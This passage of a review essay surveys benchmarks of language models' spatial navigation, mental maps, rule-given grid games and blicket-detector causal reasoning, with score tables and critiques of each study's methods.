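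Opus 5 finished the game in 76 turns, where perfect play takes 48. Its score on the path-length measure that Anderson and colleagues proposed for navigation is therefore 48 / 76, or about 0.63. Opus 5 had more trouble with the magnifying glass than with the crank, and wasted seven turns on three wrong hypotheses about the glass. At one point it put down the lantern, which the puzzle required as a light source, and nearly left without it.

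### How much weight the result can bear

Fable 5 succeeded in two of three trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate of about 9% to 99%. James describes one complete solution by Opus 5, which proves that the model can finish the dungeon but gives little idea of how often it would. He paid for the runs himself and could not afford many. He also designed the game, built the harness and judged the models' reasoning, and nobody else has checked his judgments about what was understanding and what was luck.

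The harness is a more serious problem for comparing the models. James modified it for Fable 5 to make more use of the model's internal reasoning, then changed it again the night before Opus 5 succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5's intelligence, so a large advantage over Fable 5 would be surprising. The final changes to the harness, or chance, may explain why only Opus 5 finished. Running Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 again in the August harness would help separate these explanations.

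There is no human baseline either. James argues that people connect distant causes and effects fairly easily, and he found Opus 5's false starts familiar from his own years of playing such games. But he reports no games by people new to this dungeon. They might not succeed, since newcomers to *Zork* got no further than the models in Aiken's informal trial.

Contamination is a smaller worry than it was for *Zork*. James's public posts had described the crank and how to align the chamber since April, and Opus 5 came out in July, so its training data could in principle have included the April post. This seems unlikely, because Opus 5 suspected the foyer and the gold lock, which a model that remembered the answer would have had no reason to do. James also checked for hints or solutions leaking between parts of the harness and found none.

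A larger experiment gives a reason not to generalise from the dungeon. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested five models on 50 mazes, 35 of which contained a switch that opens a gate elsewhere in the maze. None of the models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (the successor to Opus 5), solved any of those 35. The player sees the whole maze from above but does not know what any object does. It only has to stand on the switch and use the "toggle" command to open the gate.

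Three older models, including Opus 4.8, stood on a working switch in 38 of their 105 attempts at these mazes, but they flipped a switch only twice. They mostly failed before they had any distant effect to explain. James's dungeon makes it easier to get that far. A crank with a missing handle is plainly something to repair and turn, while a circle on the floor of a maze gives no clue that it can be used. The grinding sound and the changing diagram also confirm that turning the crank has done something.

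The mazes also relied heavily on vision, because the models saw only pictures and had to compare each one with the next to work out what an action had changed. In preliminary runs on other mazes, the three older models solved 27 of 45 when they also got a written description of the current state, and 5 of 45 without it. The dungeon describes everything in words, so Opus 5 never had to find the open passage in a picture.

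## Mental maps: tests borrowed from the study of animals and people

Rats cannot describe a maze, so psychologists infer what they know about it from the routes they take. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) trace the idea of a cognitive map to the psychologist Edward Tolman, whose rodents explored a maze that contained no reward. When a reward later appeared, the rodents quickly found the shortest route to it, so they must have learned the layout beforehand.

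Psychologists can question people directly. After people have walked through a building or watched a video of the walk, psychologists ask them to imagine standing at one landmark and point to another that is out of sight, to estimate straight-line distances, or to sketch a map. They may also ask them to repeat the route or find a shortcut. Suppose someone has gone from the kitchen to the study of the three-room house only through the hall, one step south and one step east. The study is south-east of the kitchen, so they have to point in a direction they have never walked. The straight-line distance is √2, or about 1.4 steps, although they walked 2.

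To retrace a route, a person needs only route knowledge, such as the list "left at the painting, right at the clock". That list contains no shortcuts, so someone who takes one must have combined several things they know about the place, unless they found it by luck or path integration.

### A detour in a story about six rooms

Momennejad and colleagues turned such experiments into short stories for language models. In one story, the player goes from a lobby through rooms 1 and 3 to room 5, where a chest holds $10. It starts again and goes through rooms 2 and 4 to room 6, where a chest holds $50. The story hides a *graph*, a set of places and the links between them:

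- lobby → 1 → 3 → 5 ($10)
- lobby → 2 → 4 → 6 ($50)

In the detour version, the usual door from room 4 to room 6, which holds $50, no longer opens. The lobby has a new door to room 7, which leads to room 8 and then to room 6. From the lobby, the model has to choose the room that leads to the most money.

The right answer is room 7. A player that repeats its best route chooses room 2 and gets stuck in room 4, while one that switches to the other route it knows chooses room 1 and gets $10. In another version, the links at the ends of the routes swap, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The best choice is then room 1, and the player has to join the start of one old route to the end of the other.

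The researchers tested eight models on six graphs, from simple lines to dense clusters of rooms. They also used versions of the stories with people or objects in place of rooms. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 averaged 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It also averaged 0.55 on detours like the one above.

In the dense clusters, models could list which pairs of rooms were connected, but when they planned a route they invented connections, took needlessly long routes or walked in loops. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans included a connection that did not exist. When it had to find the shortest path to a room in the next cluster, it failed all 30 times at the least random setting. Models did worse on a tree of seven rooms than on twelve rooms in parallel lines, so the number of rooms alone does not explain the errors.

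Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had little or no ability to use cognitive maps. They suspected that the models succeeded in the simple stories because the text already laid out each route from start to finish. The detour story above does this by listing the three new links in order. However, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on ordinary shortcuts from 0.56 to 1.00. This complicates their conclusion, because it shows that at least some of GPT-4's errors came from answering without working through the steps. The instruction did not help with shortcuts that involved teleportation. The study also had no human scores on the same stories, which would have shown how confusing the stories were.

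### SPACE and its answer, "Not yet"

Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) answered the title question of *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* with "Not yet". They tested models from 2024 and earlier on their benchmark, SPACE, which has 15 tests. Five are large-scale tests about places a person moves through, and ten are small-scale tests about shapes or objects a person can see all at once.

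For the large-scale tests, the researchers built ten layouts, many of them from earlier animal and human experiments, and made three versions of each with different pictures on the walls as landmarks. A model first saw a walkthrough, then answered four-option multiple-choice questions about directions, distances and maps. In the last two tests, the model had to navigate the layout itself. To test route retracing, the researchers showed it the shortest path and had it repeat that path. To test shortcuts, they showed it a roundabout path when a shorter, unseen one existed. They scored both tests with Anderson and colleagues' measure, success weighted by path length.

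Each place came in three formats: a series of first-person images, a series of overhead pictures of the 2.5-metre square around the player, and the same squares as grids of text characters. The table shows GPT-4o's scores in each format. The 29 human participants answered only the multiple-choice questions, without pen or paper.

| Large-scale test | People, first-person images | GPT-4o, first-person images | GPT-4o, overhead images | GPT-4o, text grids | Chance |
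|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 82.8 | 32.0 | 29.5 | 28.7 | 25 |
| Distances | 83.2 | 36.5 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 25 |
| Choosing the right map | 96.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 25 |
| Retracing a route | not tested | 6.6 | 23.6 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Finding a shortcut | not tested | 6.4 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 0 |

GPT-4o did about as badly at retracing a route as at finding a shortcut. A player who knows the route but has no mental map should retrace it well and do badly at finding shortcuts. GPT-4o could not reliably repeat a path it had just seen, so it lacked more than a mental map. Overhead views made it much better at moving around but no better at judging directions.

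Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked whether the models had simply misread the images. GPT-4o named the landmark in a first-person image every time. But when shown two consecutive images and asked whether the camera had moved forward, turned left, turned right or stayed still, it was right only 59.3% of the time. A model that misjudges so many single movements cannot work out a whole route from them, so the first-person scores may partly reflect poor vision. The text grids give better evidence of a spatial failure, because GPT-4o answered 90.9% of basic questions about their contents correctly but was still close to chance on directions.

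The small-scale tests mostly come from paper-and-pencil tests that psychologists give to people. The researchers converted nine of the ten into text by drawing the shapes or objects as grids of characters.

| Small-scale test | People, images | GPT-4o, images | People, text | GPT-4o, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a rotated shape | 78.5 | 33.3 | 90.0 | 41.9 |
| Say where an object is from another object's viewpoint | 80.0 | 26.5 | 75.0 | 55.5 |
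| Predict the water level in a tilted container | 94.0 | 59.0 | no text version | no text version |
| Fit pieces together into a square | 84.0 | 27.0 | 92.0 | 50.5 |
| Match the angle between two lines | 82.0 | 26.5 | 98.0 | 66.5 |
| Find target objects among distractors | 95.0 | 70.2 | 96.0 | 98.8 |
| Get through a maze in full view | not tested | 10.4 | not tested | 21.5 |
| Recall the order of taps on blocks | 100 | 68.0 | 100 | 82.5 |
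| Add two grids of dots by a rule | 98.0 | 40.5 | 98.0 | 93.5 |
| Search boxes without reopening empty ones | not tested | 40.0 | not tested | 76.7 |

Chance is 25% on the multiple-choice tests, zero for the maze and about a third for the boxes. The text versions of the rotation, fitting and angle tests are easier than the originals, partly because the rotating shapes become flat, so the gains on those tests overstate the effect of switching from images to text. The other text versions match their image versions closely. When adding the grids of dots, for example, GPT-4o scored 40.5% with images and 93.5% with text. It could evidently remember and combine positions when they were given as text, but it was far weaker when it had to move through a maze or reason from another viewpoint.

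Ramakrishnan and colleagues judged the models to be less spatially intelligent than animals. No animal took these tests, and the people did not attempt the two that most resemble animal experiments, so the comparison with animals rests on earlier research. The gap between the models and people on the multiple-choice questions is much better established.

### Exploring, or reading an explorer's log

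In SPACE's large-scale tests, the researchers chose what the model saw before it had to answer or move. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the model choose what to look at. They put it in three connected rooms, each a six-by-six grid with four objects, and told it to learn the layout. It could turn, look at anything within a 90-degree field of view, or go to an object it could see. After at most 20 steps, it answered questions such as what it would see from a given object or where all the objects belonged on a map.

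Each room had a text version and an image version. When the model looked, the text version returned phrases such as "chair is front-left and near", and the image version returned a rendered picture. The researchers compared the model's own exploration with a passive condition, in which it answered the same questions after reading a log from a simple program that had explored the rooms. The table gives average scores. The human scores come from only three people, each of whom did five text scenes and five image scenes.

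| Player | Text, given a log | Text, exploring | Images, given a log | Images, exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 57.1 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 81.5 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 43.1 | 29.6 |
| People | not tested | 86.7 | not tested | 96.4 |

All three models did worse when they explored for themselves, whereas Zhang and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people learned a place better by exploring it than by passively receiving the same information. The comparison is imperfect because the models had less information when they explored. The program that produced the text logs chose its viewpoints to remove every ambiguity, and no model gathered as much. The drop therefore combines the effects of poor exploration and any difficulty in exploring and remembering at the same time. To separate these effects, the researchers could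 have given each model's own log to a fresh copy of that model.

A simpler program, also tried in the text rooms, stopped at various points and at each stop just turned around and looked. Its logs were about 9 steps long, compared with 11.4 for GPT-5.2's own exploration and 13.5 for Gemini 3 Pro's. With these shorter logs, GPT-5.2 still scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.7%. When exploring for themselves, the models had wasted steps or looked in the wrong places.

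To measure what each look was worth, the researchers counted the positions that remained possible for every object. If there are *N* objects, *M* possible positions for each at the start and *Cᵢ* for object *i* later on, the information gained is

1 − Σ log₂ max(1, *Cᵢ*) / (*N* log₂ *M*).

For one object, narrowing 64 positions to 8 gives 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, and finding its exact position gives 1. GPT-5.2 gained information quickly at first and then levelled off. It tended to rush through each new door before it had finished looking around the room, and it often stopped exploring too early. Gemini 3 Pro usually scanned a room before leaving. With four rooms instead of two, the number of points GPT-5.2 lost to exploring rose from 14.5 to 20.5 in text. For Gemini 3 Pro, it fell from 6.1 to 3.5 in text but rose with images.

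### Maps that decay

Zhang and colleagues also had the two strongest models write down a map after every step. The final maps were about 80% correct in text, but with images GPT-5.2's were 32.2% correct and Gemini 3 Pro's 52.1%. The models usually identified which way they were facing. With images, though, they often failed to identify which way an object faced, and both later replaced correct positions with wrong ones.

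A written map may understate what a model knows, since making the models write one before answering slightly lowered their scores. When the researchers supplied the true map instead, both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so most of the difficulty lay in building a map rather than using one. In CogEval, models could list the connections but not plan with them. The two results are consistent only if newer models had become much better at combining facts. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) did find that open models stored relationships mainly as separate pairs and joined them when a question required it.

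In a final test, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects and sent each model back to find the changes. In text, both models found nearly all of them. With images, GPT-5.2 identified 68.0% of the moved objects but only 14.3% of the turned ones. In 68.9% of cases, it still reported a turned object's old direction after exploring the rooms again. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 51.1% of cases.

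### What has caught up

By early 2026, the best models were close to people on many of these skills in text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.9% and 81.0% at placing all the objects on a map after exploring in text, while the three human participants scored 66.6% without drawing instruments and 100% with them. With images, both models still scored only 36.7% at imagining the view from another object, a task on which the people made no mistakes. *4MT-VLM* (2026) cites a study of 43 models that found a similar bias towards the model's own viewpoint.

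*KilometerVision* (Mahendran, King and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on questions about videos of city walks up to about a kilometre long. People averaged 71.3%, the best model, GPT-5, averaged 45%, and guessing would score 20%. Two models beat people at recognising that a walk had returned to an earlier spot, but their reasoning showed that they did this by matching pictures. GPT-5 was well below people at estimating straight-line distances and at picking out the walk on a map.

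The main comparison in Mahendran and colleagues' study is too harsh to establish their conclusion that such models cannot do path integration. Each model saw only 32 frames, while people watched the full video. In a ten-minute video, those frames are about 19 seconds apart, so a model can easily miss a turn. With more frames, GPT-5's score rose to 57%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve, so missing frames were not the only problem.

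The newest scores come from *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in 30 real places that players had rebuilt in the video game *Minecraft*. Each of the 180 tasks lists 2 to 12 stops, and the model has to visit them in order, finding its own way through streets, doors and stairs. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, and the older Claude Opus 5 completed 50.6%. Opus 5.5 improved most over Opus 5 inside buildings, where the score rose from 32.7% to 63.6%.

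These scores do not show that the models can build a map from memory. The game supplies an overhead map with the stops marked, so the model doesn't have to estimate the direction or distance of its goal. It does have to find out which routes are open, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, was good at finding detours. In the White House, it and the much weaker DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came through the same doorway and met a blocked passage. DeepSeek spent 142.7 minutes going back through nearby rooms until it ran out of steps. GPT-6 Astra looked around, went back to another doorway and got past the obstacle in 2.4 minutes.

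Weaker models also struggle with more than finding the way. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 23.9% to 21.1% when Cao and colleagues painted the route on the ground as a green trail with arrows. Even the two leading models wasted a lot of movement. Dividing each one's path-length score by its success rate gives an average efficiency on completed tasks of about 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, though they did not complete the same tasks.

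Late-2026 models can thus usually reach a marked place and get around an obstacle on the way. It is less clear whether they can point to an unseen landmark or keep an accurate map from images alone, because the low scores on those skills come from models from 2025 and earlier.

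## Grid games whose rules are given

In some grid games, the player sees the whole board and reads the rules before its first move. It only has to locate things, plan a route and follow it, without exploring or finding hidden causes. The grid below follows the rules of a game from *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026). The word "nokey" marks the player before it has the key, and the player wins by reaching the exit with it.

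```
wall   wall   wall   wall   wall   wall
wall   key    wall   floor  exit   wall
wall   floor  wall   floor  wall   wall
wall   floor  nokey  floor  floor  wall
wall   wall   wall   wall   wall   wall
```

The exit is four moves away (right, up, up, right), but reaching it without the key has no effect. The shortest winning plan takes ten moves. The player goes left, up and up to the key, then down, down, right, right, up, up and right to the exit.

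A player can go wrong at several points. It has to find its own cell and work out from the rules that the key comes first. The key and the exit are in the same row with a wall between them, so a player that takes the key and heads straight for the exit hits the wall. Picking up the key also changes the player's label to "withkey", and the player has to recognise itself under the new name. A language model also reads the grid as one long line of words, where the cell to the right is the next word but the cell below is six words further on.

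### A hundred arcade games in text

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns a collection of 118 arcade-style games into a test for language models. The games are written in the Video Game Description Language, which defines a game by its objects, what happens when two of them touch, and how the game ends. In the game with a key and an exit, for example, the line `exit withkey > killSprite scoreChange=2` removes the exit and adds two points when a player with the key touches it. Another line makes the player win when no exit is left. A new game needs only a short list of such lines and a drawn level, so testers can keep making games that no model has trained on.

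The harness translates the rules into English. Before every move it sends the model these rules, a map made of characters, a key to them, the player's position and the available actions. It sends no record of earlier moves. Li and colleagues tried including up to 20,000 tokens of history, but in most games the models didn't win more often.

The paper's sample prompt includes the mistaken advice to avoid "enemies (gems)", although its key has separate characters for enemies and diamonds. A model that followed this advice could lose without making a spatial mistake.

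The researchers measured play in several ways:

- The *meaningful step ratio* is the share of moves that change the score or something in the game world. It excludes doing nothing, repeating a useless move and trivially undoing a recent one.
- *Step efficiency* is 1 − (average steps to win / maximum steps). A player who wins in 100 steps out of a possible 1,000 scores 0.9.
- The *overall score* is the average of the meaningful step ratio, the win rate, the points earned and an inverted count of steps, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

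These measures can mislead and are harder to interpret than win rates. In the grid above, the player has to go up to the key and come straight back down, which the first measure might count as undoing a move. GPT-4o-mini's overall score was higher in *Brainman*, which it never won (0.450), than in *Surround*, which it won every time (0.349).

GPT-4o-mini played 540 levels of the 118 games and failed 477. Li and colleagues then compared several models on six games with five levels each. The table shows some of the win rates, along with those of two programs that are not language models. OLETS searches by trying out sequences of moves in a simulation before choosing one, and PPO learns by trial and error.

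| Player | *Aliens* | *Boulderdash* | *Escape* | *Realsokoban* | *Sokoban* | *Zelda* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning off | 16.0% | 0% | 36.0% | 4.0% | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 54.5% | 0% | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| o3-mini | 80.0% | 0% | 44.0% | 0% | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| OLETS | 100% | 56.0% | 68.0% | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% |
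| PPO | 64.0% | 0% | 12.0% | 0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |

The search program OLETS did best overall, but unlike the language models, it could look ahead in a simulation. Even so, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, won *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, about twice as often as OLETS.

### What went wrong, and what coordinates repaired

Many of the errors were spatial. Models confused up with down or rows with columns, and so misjudged which cells were next to each other. They also treated distant objects as adjacent because they were on the same line of the map. One common failure was to keep walking into a wall with a key on the other side. The model seemed to have identified the key as its goal but could not plan a route around the wall.

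Other errors had little to do with space. When the player's label changed from "nokey" to "withkey", some models, including Gemini Pro, treated "withkey" as a new object and behaved as if the player had vanished. o3-mini did not make this mistake with the same prompt. Models also chose to do nothing while standing near a key or a switch, perhaps because they treated being close as enough.

Li and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One listed objects with their coordinates, such as "row=2, col=7" for a diamond, and the other had the model assess what lay in each direction around the player. The paper reports that these changes helped the models understand the layout, but its evidence for coordinates is weak. With coordinates, GPT-4o-mini's win rate rose from 0 to 8% in *Aliens* and from 0 to 4% in *Escape*, and stayed at zero in the other four games. At 25 runs per game, that is three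 extra wins, which is not statistically significant. The researchers tested coordinates on the weakest model in their comparison, so a model that plans better might have gained more.

### A locked exit and four small models

Jiwatode and colleagues built three games in the same description language to study navigation without the enemies and other complications of arcade games. The first is a plain maze, the second adds the key and the locked exit, and the third has red and blue keys with matching doors. Each game has five levels, which grow from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10 cells as the mazes become denser. They tested four open Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

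Before the games, the researchers placed the player on random empty cells and asked each model for the player's coordinates. The smallest model failed completely. The larger ones did better, but exact answers were still uncommon. Models that could not give the player's position sometimes won anyway. Jiwatode and colleagues suggest that these models relied on what was near the player. In the grid above, a model can move the player right because the next word is "floor", without knowing that the player is in the third column.

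Across all models and settings, the win rate fell from about 40% on the easiest level to 27%, 25%, 19% and finally 12% on the hardest. It was about 33% in the plain maze, 24% with one key and 17% with two.

Extended reasoning made the largest difference, raising the average win rate from 7.8% to 43.3%. But it took about 86 seconds per move instead of half a second, and only 59.7% of runs reached an ending, compared with 98.6% without it. Small models often get caught in repetitive reasoning and never produce a usable command. Of the runs with reasoning that reached an ending, about 73% were wins. Many of the failures with reasoning may therefore have come from breakdowns rather than bad routes, although harder levels may also have caused more breakdowns.

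Models also won more often when they planned several moves at once. They won 31.0% of games when they planned ten moves at a time and 17.8% when they chose one. Only the player moves in these mazes, so a good plan still works when the model carries it out. A ten-move plan would be riskier in a game with moving enemies.

The researchers also tested whether models play better with a written causal model of the game, a structured file listing what each action changes, what happens when objects touch, what earns points and what ends the game. A language model wrote this file from the game's code and level layout. The table shows win rates with and without it.

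| Model | Without causal model | With causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 33.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.1% | 43.3% |

The 8-billion-parameter model had four more wins in 180 runs, a gain the paper treats as important but which could easily be chance. The 4-billion-parameter model won nine fewer. The largest model benefited more clearly in speed, as its average time per move fell from 46.6 to 29.7 seconds. The effect on wins was probably small partly because the prompt already described the rules in English. The experiment therefore compares two ways of stating the rules and does not measure how much a player gains from knowing them.

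Results for such small models do not apply to frontier models. On Snorkel AI's *snorkel spatial*, a set of problems about a two-dimensional grid world, GPT-5.4 scored 99% and the open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 52.7%. GPT-OSS 120B is about fifteen times the size of the largest Qwen3 model that Jiwatode and colleagues tested.

### The same puzzles in one go and step by step

*SPaRC*, by Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues, contains 1,000 puzzles modelled on the video game *The Witness*. They require much harder planning than a maze, which has few rules to satisfy on the way to the exit. The player draws a line along the edges of a grid, from a start to an end, that never crosses itself. The line divides the grid into regions, and squares of different colours, for example, must end up in different regions. A triangle sets how many sides of its cell the line must touch. The shortest line usually breaks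 a rule, and an early turn can cause a rule to be broken in a region at the other end of the board.

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Spatial-Gym, which lets a model solve these puzzles one move at a time. The paper compared three ways of playing the same 500 test puzzles: writing out the whole line in one answer, choosing one legal move after another, and choosing moves with the option to undo the latest ones. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

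| Model | In one go | Step by step | Step by step with backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.6 | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 16.2 | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.4 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.2 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| R1 Distill 32B | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

Playing step by step helped the weaker models because the harness offered only legal moves. When they wrote out the whole line at once, they often left gaps in it, made it cross itself or ran it through a forbidden cell, and these errors caused more than half of their failures. But much of the gain required no reasoning about the rules, since a program that chose legal moves at random solved 2.4% of the puzzles, nearly as many as the smallest model.

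The two strongest models rarely drew invalid lines, so they had less to gain. Kaesberg and colleagues think they did worse because choosing a single move shifts attention from the whole board to the next cell. An example in their paper suggests a related problem. Before its first move in an easy puzzle, GPT-OSS 120B worked out the full five-move solution. On its second move, its reasoning was inconclusive about where the line had started, and it worked out the rest of the route again. It still solved that puzzle, but on a harder one the new plan might conflict with moves it had already made. A harness that passed the first plan to later moves would test whether this replanning contributes to the worse results.

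The researchers also suggest that the training data may have contained solutions in one format, which a model might memorise but fail to use in another. They offer no direct evidence for this.

The strongest models seldom used backtracking, which could have let them repair early mistakes. When it was allowed, GPT-OSS 120B reached the end point in 94% of puzzles instead of 85%, but solved 10.2% instead of 16.0%. Kaesberg and colleagues explain this by comparing the models with a second simple program, which always takes the shortest route and ignores the other rules. It reached the end every time and solved 6.4% of the puzzles. Models that could backtrack tended to draw shorter lines, as this program does. Weak models' scores rose towards the program's, while GPT-OSS 120B left out detours that the rules required.

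People solved 98.0% of the puzzles, and 94.5% of the hard ones. They also worked step by step, but they saw pictures and used an interactive display. They spent up to 13 times as long on hard puzzles as on easy ones. When the models wrote out whole solutions, their effort barely rose with difficulty. GPT-OSS 120B solved 64.0% of the puzzles in the easiest group this way and 3.4% of those in the hardest.

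### Writing out the board

A player's score can also depend on how the harness writes the same board. *SpatialBench* gave models 5 × 5 mazes in two forms, a drawing made of characters and a list of which cells connect. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the mazes from the list and 34% from the drawing, reasoning step by step both times. The list states every connection, but in the drawing the model has to find the cell above or below by comparing positions on different lines. A low score on the drawing may therefore reflect trouble reading the maze rather than trouble planning a route.

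Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, varied how the prompt presented the game state in three kinds of game, using open models with up to 70 billion parameters. One game was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves three disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.67 out of 1 when sentences described the pegs, 0.27 with a structured list, and 0.22 with a grid of numbers. The grid marked empty places with −1, which some models treated as a disk. Sentences were the most reliable format across models, although DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.45 with the structured list and 0.33 with sentences, a difference that was not statistically significant.

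Replacing the full record of a model's moves with a running summary had mixed effects. In *Messenger*, the player has to collect a message and carry it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. With the summary, DeepSeek-R1 14B rose from 0.53 to a perfect 1.00, but the much smaller LLaVA-Phi3 fell from 0.24 to 0.14. Summaries failed when the model left out a crucial distance or wrote down something that had not happened.

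The most surprising result comes from a game in which the player has to find a named object in a grid and pick it up. Qwen2.5-VL 7B succeeded 24% of the time with no map, 68% when it drew its own map in text, and only 16% when given a correct map. Wong and colleagues conclude that drawing the map helps because it makes the model work through where everything is, though they note that the supplied map may have used an unfamiliar layout. Drawing a map may also help simply because the model reasons at greater length, which they could have tested by asking for an equally long piece of ordinary reasoning.

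Neither kind of map significantly helped two other small models. Stronger models may not share this weakness, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made good use of a supplied map in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### Newer scores on the line puzzles

The same issue affects pictures. In August 2026, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues returned to the 500 line-drawing puzzles in *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, testing newer open models that again wrote out each solution in one go. Qwen 3.5 397B solved 14.4% of the puzzles from the original picture, 38.0% of the same puzzles from text, and 48.4% from a picture with coordinates in the cells and words in place of the symbols.

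In a separate test with the original pictures, the model correctly identified only 48% of end points and 21% of the gaps that block the line, usually mistaking them for ordinary path. With the labels, it identified all of them. A model that cannot identify where the line must end or which edges it must avoid has little chance of planning a valid solution. Labels did not help Gemma 3 27B or Mistral Small 3.2, which stayed below 1% with every kind of picture.

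Even with text input, Qwen 3.5 397B solved far more puzzles than GPT-OSS 120B had in April, so the earlier scores did not show a lasting limit on open models. Qwen still scored far below the human score of 98.0%, and its accuracy dropped sharply on the two hardest levels even when every symbol was labelled.

None of these studies of grid games tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The nearest evidence about frontier models comes from the 80 written spatial questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, on which GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 93.8%. Fifteen of the sixteen models missed at most one of the questions about satisfying several constraints at once. Those questions did not require a model to carry out a plan over many moves.

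## Discovering causes by experiment

A *blicket detector* is a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects, called *blickets*, on it. Psychologists use it to study how children learn about causes. Blickets look like any other objects, so the player can find them only by putting objects on the machine and watching the light. Because the test requires almost no spatial reasoning and knowledge of everyday objects doesn't help, it is a good way to study causal reasoning separately from the other abilities that games require.

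Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, and the machine follows one of two rules. Under the *one-blicket rule*, it lights up if at least one blicket is on it. Under the *two-blicket rule*, it needs at least two. Each object either is or isn't a blicket, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of blickets. Combining each set with each rule gives 16 hypotheses. In the table, A and B are the blickets and the machine follows the two-blicket rule, but the player doesn't know this.

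| Test | Light | Hypotheses left | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Off | 12 | One blicket is enough and A is a blicket |
| B alone | Off | 10 | One blicket is enough and B is a blicket |
| A and B | On | 2 | Everything except the two-blicket rule with A and B both blickets |
| A and C | Off | 1 | C is a blicket too |

If the remaining hypotheses are equally likely, a test that reduces their number from *N* to *N′* gains log₂(*N* / *N′*) bits of information. The four tests gain about 0.4, 0.3, 2.3 and 1 bits, which add up to the 4 bits needed to pick one hypothesis out of 16. The player could have started slightly better by testing A and B together. Eight hypotheses would remain whether or not the light came on, so this test would always gain 1 bit, while testing A alone gains 0.8 bits on average.

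Consider a player who assumes the one-blicket rule. After A and B have failed, it suspects only C, so it tests C alone. The light stays off, and the player concludes that there are no blickets. That test ruled out only one of the ten remaining hypotheses, and the player never tried a pair. This player chose its tests badly, but a player can also choose good tests and misread the results, or read them correctly and keep a belief that they contradict.

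### Children, GPT-3 and PaLM

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave 85 children aged four and five a virtual blicket detector. The children first watched a demonstration of two other machines. Some saw that one machine needed one blicket and the other needed two, while for the rest the demonstration left the rules unclear. All the children then experimented freely with a third machine and new objects.

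On average, the children made the machine light up within 25 seconds and went on experimenting for more than two minutes. They tested it 9 to 15 times but tried only about four or five different combinations, often putting the same objects on in a different order. These repeats would have been useless if the children had known that the machine was reliable and that order didn't matter, but they didn't know this. The researchers suggest that they may have been considering possibilities outside the two rules. The children then identified blickets with some success, though far from perfectly.

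The language models of the time had an easier task because they did not have to choose which tests to run. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 and Google's PaLM read a description of the demonstrations and of a full set of tests on the new machine. GPT-3 named every blicket but also between one and seven other objects, including some that belonged to the earlier machines. PaLM named only objects from the right machine and sometimes gave a perfect answer, but was unreliable when the demonstrations had left the rules unclear. The study reports only one result for each condition, so it is better evidence of the kinds of errors these models made than of their error rates.

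### Models that choose their own tests

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the machine into a text game. The player is in a room with four or eight objects, two of them blickets, and types commands such as "put object 0 on machine". It has up to 32 steps and can stop early. The harness then shows the player the full record and asks whether each object is a blicket. The game's version of the harder rule requires every blicket to be on the machine, which is equivalent to the two-blicket rule when there are exactly two.

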